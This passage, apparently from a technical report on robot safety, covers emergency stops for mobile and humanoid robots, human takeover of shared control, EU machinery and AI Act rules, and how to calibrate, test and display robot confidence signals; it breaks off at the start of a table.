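A fixed stop button works for an arm bolted to the floor. A mobile robot may be sixty metres from the nearest wall button when it starts pushing a shelf over. The maker can put a button on the robot, but then the worker has to catch the robot to press it. If the robot has a two-metre lead and moves at 1 m/s, a worker walking at 1.5 m/s needs four seconds to reach it from behind. Approaching from the front is quicker but puts the worker in the robot's path.

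A handheld wireless stop lets a worker halt a robot from a distance, but it depends on a radio link that can fail. If pressing the button sends a "stop" message, the robot keeps moving when that message is blocked. In a safer design, the handset continuously sends a "keep going" signal, and the robot halts when the signal stops arriving, whether because someone pressed the button, the battery died or a steel rack got in the way.

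That design turns every radio problem into a false stop, so someone has to choose how long a gap in the signal the robot should tolerate. If it waits 0.5 seconds, it travels another half metre at 1 m/s before braking, which raises the 2.25 metres to 2.75. A wait of 0.1 seconds adds only 10 cm, but the robot may then halt many times a shift in an aisle with poor reception. Staff who have to walk over and restart it each time will look for a way to disable the function. Improving radio coverage is probably better than lengthening the wait.

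Wireless stops also make it harder to know which robots will stop. A worker needs to know whether the handset halts one robot or all of them, and whether it is connected, because a disconnected button looks the same as a working one. ISO 13850 has separate clauses on portable control stations and on resetting a stop triggered from a cordless station. The reset clause is probably there because someone holding a handset may be unable to see the robot they are about to release.

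Stopping a mobile robot at an arbitrary point can also create a hazard, for example if it blocks a fire door or halts on a ramp with a tall load. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for robots that lose permission to continue. The team should then withdraw permission at random points in the task, compare what the robot does with the approved plan, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. This approach suits an orderly withdrawal better than an emergency, when a robot that keeps driving to its approved parking spot could run someone over.

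Standards for mobile robots are still incomplete. The UK standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks leaves out robots that balance. ISO has a working draft for other industrial robots that travel on the ground.

### Humanoids that fall when the power goes

A wheeled cart usually stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid needs its motors to remain upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over. If a stiff body 1.7 metres tall tips over from standing, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s ($\sqrt{3gL}$, where *L* is its height and *g* is gravity). A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it may still fall on a worker who pressed the stop button because it was standing too close.

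A category 1 stop could have the robot kneel or sit down and then cut the power. That takes longer, and the robot's balance control has to work throughout. Category 2 has a similar problem because a balancing robot must keep making small corrections to stay upright, and it may take a step if someone bumps into it. In many newer humanoids the balance controller is a learned model, so a safe stop depends on the kind of software that the stop circuit is meant to avoid relying on.

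One partial solution is to put a time limit on the controller. When someone presses the button, a conventional safety circuit gives the robot, say, two seconds to lower itself, then cuts the power whether or not it has finished. The designer could also give the arms and legs separate stops, since ISO 13850 allows a button to cover one section of a machine. Cutting power to the arms would stop a gripper from crushing a hand while the legs kept the robot standing. The robot could still fall with either design, so people need to stay out of reach of the robot and its load if it toppled.

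The standard meant to deal with this is still a draft. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and some wheeled robots. It excludes robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control and any robot used outside industrial workplaces. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, the stage at which national bodies comment on the text. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow.

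More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, gave that timetable in early 2026. She called it fast for a standard, and named falls after a loss of power as one of the new risks the standard has to address. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety, including control methods that cope with falls and broken parts. It also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

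Until 2028, an employer who brings in a humanoid robot has to rely on its own risk assessment and the manufacturer's information. A safety representative can start by asking what the robot does in the three seconds after someone presses the button, in each position it takes up during the job. If the supplier has only tested the button with the robot standing still and empty-handed, that question hasn't been answered.

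### Handing control to a person

A worker who takes over has to know at once what the machine was doing. A depot worker who has watched a robot arm pick boxes without trouble for 20 minutes doesn't know which cart it was heading for, how heavy the box is or whether one suction cup has slipped. If finding out takes five seconds, a one-second warning is close to useless.

Most machines should stop first and hand over control afterwards. A category 2 stop holds the arm and its box still for as long as the worker needs to look. The worker then guides the arm by hand while holding down an enabling switch. Letting go of the switch triggers a protective stop. IBF Solutions' summary of ISO 10218-2 gives level d as the default for this function and 250 mm/s as the highest permitted setting for reduced speed. At that speed, the worker has time to react even to a clumsy movement. Taking over a moving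 machine is necessary only when stopping it is dangerous or impossible, for example with a flying robot or a humanoid halfway down a staircase.

People can also lose track of who is in control. The worker may think the arm is still steering while it is waiting for their input, so the box isn't lowered. Or both may steer at once, and the worker feels the arm pulling against them without knowing why. ISO 10218-1 lists a safety function called single point of control, which prevents a second control station from commanding the robot at the same time. This helps when there are two operators, but a system that deliberately blends a person's commands with a machine's has to show how much control each has.

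Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built such a system at the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere. A robot arm hangs from a cable-suspended platform that steadies itself with propellers, and an operator at a distance uses it to grip industrial valves and move heavy objects. The operator moves a second arm by hand. The robot copies the movement, and the operator feels the forces through the same device. When the robot's perception is working well, software adds a guiding force towards the target. The force on the robot is

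$$F = \alpha F_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{software}}$$

where α is the human's share of authority. SPIRIT uses only two values. As long as the estimated uncertainty about the target's position stays below a threshold, α is ½ and both sides count equally. Above the threshold, α becomes 1 and the software's guidance disappears. The researchers set the threshold at the top of the range they had measured under normal conditions. (The next section explains how a system can estimate its own uncertainty.)

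A simple calculation shows why the switch matters. Each force works roughly like a spring that pulls the gripper towards where that side thinks it should be. If the springs are equally stiff and nothing else pushes on the gripper, it comes to rest at

$$s = \alpha s_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha) s_{\text{software}}$$

Suppose the software places the valve 20 cm too far left and the operator's hand is in the right place. With α at ½, the gripper settles 10 cm left of the valve, and the operator has to push past the target to compensate. With α at 1, the gripper goes where the hand is. A sudden switch from ½ to 1 could surprise the operator, because the gripper moves 10 cm when the opposing force vanishes.

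The operator wears a mixed-reality headset that shows the scene in 3D, the current level of authority and the robot's confidence. The operator can also change the share of authority with a foot pedal. The pedal matters because the automatic switch works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. If the software is wrong but its confidence is high, α stays at ½ until the operator notices.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with 15 people who had little or no experience of remote control. Each had to grip a valve without seeing the robot directly. With an ordinary video screen and no force feedback, 13 succeeded, in an average of 160 seconds. With the headset and force feedback but no guidance, 14 succeeded, in 149 seconds. With the full system, all 15 succeeded, in 62 seconds, and reported a lower workload. The full system added only one or two successes, so the gain in speed is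 the stronger result.

The researchers then made the perception fail on purpose. All 15 participants succeeded with SPIRIT, while 6 succeeded with a version whose guidance stayed on despite the failure. The researchers say a real failure could have damaged the robot, so in that version they imitated one by shaking the guidance back and forth ten times a second. The figure of 6 therefore depends on how they simulated the failure.

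On an eight-point scale, participants rated the headset 6.8 and the force feedback 6.3 for helping them understand the robot's confidence and authority. They gave lower ratings to their awareness of the robot's position and actions (5.1) and their ability to predict its behaviour (5.2). So people can know who is in control and still be less sure what the robot will do next.

SPIRIT's most useful feature for other designers may be that α never drops below ½. The operator always has a hand on the controls and feels what the robot is doing, so a takeover means doing more of a job they are already doing. At the depot, α is effectively 0 during normal sorting, so a worker who takes over has not been controlling the arm beforehand. Giving a worker half the control all day would also remove most of the reason for buying the arm. Lee and colleagues describe another limit of their design, which assumes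 that a person can complete the task by remote control once the software drops out.

### What EU law requires of the design

EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to fit a control for a normal stop, and an emergency stop wherever one would reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and back up other safeguards. If a machine has wireless controls, a lost or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where autonomous mobile machinery needs a supervisor, that person must be able to stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, and must receive a warning when they need to intervene. Systems that learn must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

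IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts of the new robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, just before this change and under the old Directive. A robot built to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An employer who expects delivery in 2027 should ask which of the two laws the robot's declaration of conformity refers to.

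Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A stop button that makes a humanoid fall on someone would not meet this requirement. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the employer to carry out. The later discussion of legal protections covers the employer's own duties to its overseers.

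These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Machinery manufacturers have to check separately which requirements the amended Act applies directly and which they must meet through the Machinery Regulation.

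Many sorting arms may fall outside Article 14. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk when it performs a safety function and the product needs an independent assessment. At the depot, a conventional system handles safety and the model only chooses parcels. Keeping the model out of the stop circuit is still the right design, but it probably means the AI Act gives the worker no right to a screen that helps them catch a wrong pick. The employer would have to ask for that screen in the purchase contract.

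## Producing a confidence signal that can be trusted

If the depot's purchase contract requires a screen, the screen might show "62%" beside the next pick. That figure is useful only if the worker knows which outcome it gives the probability of, and if somebody has checked it against the arm's actual performance.

### What the percentage refers to

A robot system can be uncertain about several things at once, and each calls for a different remedy.

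| Source of doubt | At the sorting arm | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which object someone meant | A worker asks for "the damaged box", and two boxes have dents | Asking the worker |
| Whether the grasp will hold | One suction cup sits on a wrinkle in a plastic bag | Lifting the bag a centimetre and measuring the vacuum |
| Whether the plan will succeed | The grip is good, but cart 4 may be too full | Looking at the cart, or choosing another plan |
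| Whether the scene resembles the training data | Someone has replaced the lamps, or a customer has started shipping in foil bags | Tests under the new conditions |

The thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* argues that a single confidence score can hide these differences. It recommends tying each doubt to a particular prediction and the decision that depends on it, so that an unclear instruction leads to a question and a doubtful result leads to another look. The thesis makes this recommendation in its closing chapter and doesn't test it. But a worker who sees only "62%" probably can't tell whether to answer a question, check a cart or keep clear.

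Multiplying separate confidence figures for the object, the grasp and the plan doesn't give a reliable overall figure. If each gets 95% and their failures are independent, all three go right in about 86% of picks, but if they all fail on the same picks, the answer is 95%. The thesis warns against multiplying because one misidentified object can corrupt the instruction, the grasp and the robot's record of the scene together. All three figures may then be high only because of the same mistake.

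On many sorting arms, the confidence figure probably covers only the grasp. The Amazon model described earlier, for example, estimates whether a pick will succeed. Such a model can rate a pick at 99% even if the parcel then goes to the wrong cart.

### Checking the percentage against results

A signal is calibrated if stated confidence matches observed success, so that about 90% of the picks given 90% succeed. To measure the calibration error, an engineer sorts past picks into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between stated and observed success in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

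$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{stated confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of picks in group *m* and *N* is the total. One shift at the depot might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Picks | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 891 | 99% | 0 points |
| 95% | 100 | 89 | 89% | 6 points |

The weighted error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 percentage points, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure. But the doubtful group fails at 11% instead of the stated 5%, and it contains 11 of the shift's 20 faults. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the true failure rate were 5%, a group of 100 would contain 11 or more failures only about 1% of the time.

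The gap can change what the worker should do. If a stop costs 40 euros and a load is worth 500, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 8%. A worker who believes the screen lets all 100 doubtful picks through, because 5% is below that threshold. If each pick involves a 500-euro load, the depot loses 5,500 euros on average, whereas stopping every time would have cost 4,000.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also use a version of the measure that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result here is 1.9 points. The most informative figure for a worker is probably the worst gap in any reasonably large group, which is 6 points.

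A well-calibrated signal also has to separate good picks from bad ones. Showing "98%" beside every pick would give a calibration error of zero at this depot, but it wouldn't help the worker see which picks were more likely to fail. Researchers often measure separation with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is rated riskier than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50 out of 100 and perfect separation scores 100. The constant "98%" scores 50, and the two-group signal in the table scores about 73.

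### Five ways to obtain a signal

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The model's probabilities for the action it chose | A figure for each action | None | It rates the next movement, not the task |
| Disagreement | Several answers to the same picture | The spread between them | None | All the answers can share a mistake |
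| Conformal prediction | Any score, plus past cases with known outcomes | A set of options, or an alarm threshold | An average error rate | It lapses when conditions change |
| Learned failure detector | The model's internal activity, plus labelled successes and failures | A failure score at each moment | None by itself | It may miss failures unlike those in its training data |
| Words | A question to a language model | A phrase such as "fairly sure" | None | The phrase may not track success |

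Engineers often combine these methods. For instance, they can use a learned detector to produce a score and conformal prediction to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm.

### The model's own probabilities

OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, describes each movement with seven numbers for position, rotation and the gripper. It chooses each number from a list of possible values, much as a language model chooses the next word, and gives every value a probability. The simplest confidence signal is the average probability of the seven chosen values. It takes almost no computation, but an average can hide a low probability for the one number that matters. If six of the chosen values have a probability of 95% and the gripper value has 40%, the average is still 87%.

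Zollo and Zemel tested this signal on four models in simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. They used the model's confidence before its first movement as the forecast for the whole task. For two of the models, including OpenVLA, the calibration error tended to be lower where the robot succeeded more often. The other two showed no clear trend. The calibration error for one part of the movement could be twice that for another, and no part was consistently the worst.

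In the OpenVLA tests, calibration also changed during the task, improving sharply until about halfway and then levelling off or getting worse again. Zollo and Zemel attribute this to the fact that the probabilities describe the next movement. Once the robot has knocked over a bottle, the chance of completing the task may be close to zero, but the model can still give a high probability to whatever it does next. At the depot, the screen could show high confidence while the arm carries an empty suction cup to the cart.

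Zollo and Zemel sketched a monitor that uses the signal to stop the robot in time. It halts the robot when the robot's confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is within a few inches of an object. In one trial, this rule would have halted the robot before it touched a wine bottle that it later knocked down. In another, it would have interrupted a successful grasp. They present the monitor only as a proof of concept.

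Two simple corrections helped. The first was to average the confidence across 20 rewordings of the instruction, which cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to roughly 40% and helped the other models less. The second was to use past trials to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success. A separate curve for each part of the movement worked better than one curve for the average. At the depot, a correction of this kind would replace "95%" with "89%". The same 100 picks would still be in the doubtful group, so the worker would get a more accurate figure but no better warning about which picks will fail.

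Raw probabilities seem weakest at separating failures from successes. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in several vision-language-action models, tested four ways of turning OpenVLA's probabilities into a warning. On unseen simulated tasks, the four methods scored between 50 and 54 out of 100 on ROC-AUC, hardly better than chance, which is 50. On another model, π0-FAST, they scored between 58 and 69. These results don't contradict Zollo and Zemel's, because a model's average confidence can match its average success rate without showing which attempts will fail. The timing also differed, since Zollo and Zemel mostly used the confidence before the first movement, while *SAFE* used the highest risk score during the whole attempt.

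### Disagreement between answers

Another approach is to train several models separately, show them the same picture and measure how far apart their answers are. If five models choose five different spots on a parcel, the pick is doubtful. Drawing several answers from one model takes less computing, and works when the model's output is partly random.

*SAFE* tested the less compute-intensive version, with ten answers at each step. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, measures of spread scored between 62 and 71 on unseen tasks. That is better than the scores for raw probabilities on OpenVLA, and for one model the spread in gripper commands was the best signal. But generating ten answers took π0 about 1.5 times as long as generating one, and π0-FAST about 2.2 times as long. Such a delay matters at an arm where the worker has three seconds to react. Partly to avoid this kind of delay, Lee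 and colleagues chose an uncertainty estimate for SPIRIT that needs neither repeated answers nor several models.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five models trained on the same photographs of cardboard boxes may all make the same mistake about a foil bag. Answers from a single model have even more in common, so comparing them mainly detects uncertainty between options and may do little to detect consistent errors.

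### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction takes a score of any quality and turns it into a decision rule with a known average error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. Their system, KnowNo, is old by the standards of the field, but later robot studies build on the same idea. It works like this:

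1. The language model proposes four possible next steps for an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave". The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The engineers have already done the same for 400 scenarios in which they know the right answer. For each scenario they record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
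4. They sort the 400 scores. For a target of 90%, they take the 361st from the bottom. Suppose it is 0.8.
5. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, a person chooses.

With a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the model might give them 55% and 30%. Both are above 20%, so the robot asks which one to use.

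The guarantee comes from using the 361st score as the cutoff. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest 361 is therefore 361/401, or just over 90%, and whenever it does, the options the system keeps include the right one.

Statisticians call this average coverage under exchangeable data. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. Because the 90% is an average, it can hide large differences between types of parcel. If 90% of the depot's parcels are boxes with 95% coverage and the other 10% are bags with 45% coverage, the average is still 90%.

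Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information. If the new case were shuffled in with the 400 old ones, nobody could tell from the scores which one was new. A new parcel type breaks this condition. If the depot calibrated on cardboard boxes and a customer switches to foil bags, many of the bags' scores may fall at the top of the ranking, while the guarantee is based on only one in ten falling there. New lamps could have the same effect on every parcel at once, because they change every picture. The worker would see no sign of this, since the system would still use the 20% cut-off that the engineers calculated under the old lamps.

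The 90% also averages over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With any one set of 400, the real coverage would typically lie between about 87% and 93%. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating more strictly, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. Their guarantee for completed tasks also assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where a tired worker picks the metal bowl.

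In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives. But it deals mainly with ambiguity in the instruction or the plan, and would not detect a suction cup slipping off a correctly chosen parcel.

### Detectors that learn from failures

A learned failure detector checks for that kind of trouble during the movement. *SAFE* compares such methods and introduces its own detector, in which a small neural network computes a failure score from the activity in the last layer of the robot's model, just before the model turns that activity into movements. The researchers trained the network on attempts labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when an attempt went wrong. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step.

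Its two versions averaged 77 and 78 across the simulated benchmarks on tasks outside their training data, compared with 74 for the best alternative. The researchers also tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each. There, one version was the best of the methods compared, and the other was close to the best alternative. In their examples, the alarm came when the robot froze or an object slipped from the gripper. A score of 78 means that when a successful attempt is compared with a failed one, the successful attempt is rated riskier about one time in five.

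The detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction on successful attempts. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed failures, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. At the depot, a 5% limit would allow false alarms on up to about 49 of the 980 good picks. At that limit, if the detector also caught 15 of the 20 faults, the worker would get about 64 alarms in a shift, and fewer than a quarter would be real.

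With *n* successful attempts for calibration, the method cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 successes. A sorting arm completes that many in under an hour, but a research robot takes far longer.

Newer detectors vary this design. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm when either one does. This can catch more failures but may also raise more false alarms. For example, two detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate each could together reach 10%. *FailureSpot* (2026) focuses on when an attempt starts to fail, which is closer to what a worker needs than a judgment of the whole attempt. It also sets its threshold using successful attempts at familiar tasks, so it too depends on conditions being familiar.

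*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE* on a real arm in conditions that differed from those used in calibration, with clutter, different lighting, new objects and altered starting positions. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of failures that triggered an alarm. With the model π0, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while a rule that predicted failure every time scored 0.73.

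That comparison exaggerates the detectors' weakness, because constant alarms score well only when the robot fails more than half the time, as it did in these tests. On an arm with a 2% fault rate, they would score about 0.04. Rajaprakash and colleagues also averaged over nine thresholds, some poor choices for any real job, and had only 14 successful attempts from the original conditions for calibrating π0. But a buyer can still conclude that a detector with good published scores may do badly when the scene changes.

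To address this, the researchers deliberately added objects such as a soft toy or a marker pen, changed the background and reworded the instructions. They then ran the robot again and used the results to train and calibrate the detector. This raised the score for π0 from 0.41 to 0.54, still below that of a detector that always raises an alarm, and for π0-FAST from 0.75 to 0.81, which is above that baseline. The researchers say that this does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under changes they did not include. A depot should therefore calibrate the detector with foil bags and dim lamps before the robot encounters them on an ordinary shift.

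### Confidence in words

A robot with a language model could also answer "How sure are you?" with a phrase or a percentage. Researchers have studied such answers in chatbots, but Zollo and Zemel consider the method hard to transfer to robots. They point out that current vision-language-action models cannot answer questions in text flexibly and robustly, and that a warning has to come well before the task ends.

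The robot's statement of confidence may also come from the wrong component. If a language model talks to the worker and a separate model moves the arm, "I'm fairly sure" may be based on the instruction and the camera image but not on any information about the suction. Language models can also make false statements fluently and in a confident tone.

An employer can test a confidence phrase the same way as a number. If the system at a depot labels 200 picks "fairly sure" and 170 succeed, the phrase means 85% at that depot. If it means 85% for boxes but 60% for bags, the supplier should replace it with something more precise.

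### Why operating limits belong with the signal

All five methods can produce a confident answer in untested conditions. A model that divides 100% among its options will do so for any picture, including one unlike anything in its training data. KnowNo's fifth option lets the model reject the other four, but the model still has to detect that they are wrong. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80% to 90% for vision-language-action models on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones, but their stated confidence will not necessarily fall by the same amount.

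A percentage therefore needs to come with its operating limits: the objects, places, speeds and conditions for which the supplier has designed and tested the system. At the depot these might be cardboard boxes and padded envelopes up to 15 kilograms, a belt speed of up to 0.5 m/s, the lamps now installed, and a camera within one degree of its original angle. "95%" then means that about 95% of such picks succeed within those limits. Outside them, the figure has no established meaning and the system should withhold it.

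Many of these limits can be checked without machine learning. A scale under the belt can catch a parcel that is too heavy, a light sensor can detect a failed lamp, and a printed marker on the frame can show that someone has knocked the camera. These checks don't share the model's blind spots. Other limits, such as a box that is wet underneath, are harder to measure, so the depot still relies on the worker to notice them.

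A parcel outside the limits won't necessarily cause a failure. *SAFE* criticises detectors that treat every unfamiliar scene as a failure, because general-purpose models often succeed at new tasks. If the supplier sets the limits too narrowly, the signal will be missing for many picks that would have gone well, but the percentage will cover conditions that have hardly been tested if the limits are too wide. The buyer can check this by asking how many trials were run under each condition on the list.

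### Acceptance checks before the depot pays

Published results can't replace a test on site. Zollo and Zemel worked in simulation because thousands of trials on real robots would have been too expensive, and they say their results are no evidence of safety in real use. The depot is better placed to run real trials, since its arm already makes 1,000 picks a shift. It needs a reliable record of which picks went wrong, including parcels that somebody later finds on the wrong cart.

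A buyer should write these checks into the contract:

1. The supplier states what the figure predicts, such as "the parcel reaches the proposed cart undamaged", and who decides whether that happened.
2. The test uses the depot's own parcels, from several shifts, and none of the picks that the supplier used to train or calibrate the signal.
3. The supplier reports the number of picks, stated confidence and observed success for every confidence group. An average calibration error alone is not acceptable.
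4. The supplier reports the same figures by parcel type, camera, lighting and shift.
5. The supplier reports how many faults the signal caught, how many false alarms it raised per shift, and how many seconds before the fault each warning came.
6. The buyer deliberately breaks the operating limits, for example by turning the camera slightly, switching off a lamp or adding an unfamiliar parcel, and checks that the system withholds the figure.
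7. The supplier repeats the test after every model update, camera change or new type of parcel.

The fourth check can overturn the result of the third. The depot's 900 picks at 99% looked perfectly calibrated because 891 succeeded. But if 846 of 850 boxes and 45 of 50 bags were picked successfully, the failure rate was about 0.5% for boxes and 10% for bags. The screen showed a 1% risk for both, so anyone sorting bags would be relying on a figure ten times too low.

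The failure rate of a small group takes longer to estimate. Five failures among 50 bags could come from a true failure rate of about 3% to 22%. After ten shifts with the same results, the range narrows to roughly 7% to 13%. If the depot can't wait that long, it can run a batch of test bags filled with something worthless.

Test parcels also show what happens on picks that workers would normally override, whose outcomes are otherwise missing from the record. These are likely to be among the doubtful picks that matter most for checking the confidence signal. During the acceptance test, the arm should therefore complete its low-confidence picks, with worthless loads, nobody within reach and the stop button still working.

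## Showing confidence and limits so that workers can use them

Even after the arm has passed the acceptance checks, the worker has only about three seconds per pick to use its confidence figure to decide whether to let the arm continue, pause it for a look, reject the pick or stop the arm. A display is useful if it helps workers make the right choice more often.

A worker who sees only "95%" has to convert it to a 5% chance of a fault, recall what the load is worth, and compare the 5% with the stopping threshold, which is 8% for a 500-euro load and 2% for a 2,000-euro one. Nobody will do that 1,000 times a shift, so the screen could instead show a prompt such as "look at this one". But then the worker can't see how likely a fault is, which makes it harder to combine the warning with what they already know, for instance that the last three bags from this customer were wet.

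### Seven ways to show doubt

| Format | What it conveys | How people may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("89%") | A precise chance, if the worker knows of what | As a good mark, a battery level or the chance of failure |
| Frequency ("fails 1 time in 9") | The same chance, with the failure named | As a schedule, so that a fault is due after eight good picks |
| Coloured band | Which of a few groups the pick belongs to | Green as permission to reach in |
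| Light on the arm | That this pick needs a look | As a power or fault light |
| Sound | That something needs a look now, even to someone facing away | As coming from another machine |
| Slowed or hesitant motion | Doubt about the movement the worker is watching | As a breakdown |
| Request for help | What the system is unsure about | Silence as a sign that all is well |

*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a percentage with a motion cue as ways for a driverless car to show pedestrians how confident it was. Twenty-six people aged 18 to 34 wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated street at night as the car approached. In one version, the car braked smoothly and a screen on its front showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In the other, it showed no percentage but braked, sped up and braked again, more erratically when its confidence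 was low. The car always stopped, but participants didn't know it would.

Participants found the percentage more visible and intuitive and felt safer with it, and nineteen preferred it. But four mistook it for the car's battery level, and one first thought the display was an advertisement. Seven recognised the uneven braking as hesitation, while others thought the car had a fault or had changed its mind. Nobody had explained the displays beforehand, so an employer could probably prevent the battery mistake with a label and a short briefing.

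Preventing a display and a movement from contradicting each other is harder. On average, the car seemed more confident when it braked smoothly with "20%" on its screen than when it braked unevenly. Similarly, an arm that swings quickly towards a cart may look more confident than the "62%" displayed beside it would suggest.

A high percentage can also mean the opposite of what people expect. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), people taught a robot arm to clean while a screen showed its uncertainty, so a figure near 100% meant that the robot was unsure. If a depot buys one arm that displays confidence and another that displays uncertainty, "95%" will mean opposite things on the two screens.

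A frequency avoids that problem because it states the failure explicitly. For the depot's doubtful picks, "89%" and "fails 1 time in 9" describe the same risk, but 89% sounds like a good score. The frequency takes longer to read, though, so it may work better on a training card or a wall chart than on a screen that changes every 29 seconds.

Coloured bands show less detail than exact probabilities, but that may not matter much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI system. People were about as accurate when they learned only which of three levels the AI's assessment fell into as when they saw the exact probability. The researchers call the three levels a "stoplight", but they displayed each one as a probability. The experiment supports using three levels, but it didn't test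 how people read colours. Some workers can't tell red from green, so each band also needs a short label, such as "check grip".

A robot's motion can signal its confidence to a worker who is watching the arm instead of the screen. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) reports an earlier finding that observers judge a robot's uncertainty more reliably when designers build it into the robot's behaviour. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, showed 55 people animations of an arm reaching for an object in four ways. Forty-seven recognised the direct movement as confident, and 34 recognised the one with five pauses and three slow retreats as hesitant. Another 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful, a mistake that would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to look. More retreats made the arm seem more hesitant, so motion can also show degrees of doubt. Recognition would probably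 be lower on a busy shift, because the participants knew they were judging expressive behaviour, saw all four clips together and chose from a list.

The pauses in the hesitant movement also add about 8 seconds to each doubtful pick, so 100 doubtful picks would add about 14 minutes a shift. Moving at half speed adds three seconds per doubtful pick, or about 5 minutes a shift, and doubles the worker's time to react. However, this depot's floor scanner also slows the arm when somebody comes near, so the worker would need a separate light to tell the two kinds of slowing apart.

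A request for help can name the problem, as in "Two dented boxes. Which one?", but the system first has to detect that it needs help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the AI has to find and place it. The models asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions, although GPT-4.1 placed the wrong piece almost half the time. GPT-5, which asked most often, did so in 11% of the cases where the recorded placement had been right and 22% where it had been wrong, so it missed most of the cases where a question might have helped.

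Bector and colleagues note that the requirements in ISO 10218-2 don't specify how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence to people nearby. The supplier and the buyer therefore choose the format. For doubtful picks, the sorting arm could reasonably slow to half speed, turn on a light and show a few words on the screen about what to check.

### Showing that no estimate applies

When the system withholds the confidence figure because a pick is outside its operating limits, workers can easily miss the blank space or may think the display has frozen. Showing "0%" or the worst colour would also mislead them, because the pick may well succeed.

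The screen should name the limit that no longer holds and the action to take, for example "Camera has moved. No estimate. Call the engineer." If a failed lamp puts the whole shift outside the limits, one standing notice and a slower arm are better than 1,000 separate warnings. The employer should also post the limits beside the arm in terms workers can check by eye, such as "boxes and padded envelopes only". A worker who notices a wet box can act on that only if they know nobody has tested the arm on wet boxes.

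### Where to set the alert

An alert interrupts the worker, so somebody has to decide how doubtful a pick must be to trigger one. At the depot, alerts on the 100 picks with 95% confidence catch 11 of the shift's 20 faults. The other 89 alerts are false, and the remaining 9 faults pass without an alert.

The supplier can move that threshold. Suppose a finer score ranks all 1,000 picks from most to least doubtful, and a pause costing five euros is enough to show whether a flagged pick is going wrong. The last column gives the cost of the additional pauses per additional fault caught.

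| Picks flagged | Faults flagged | False alerts | Faults missed | Cost per additional fault |
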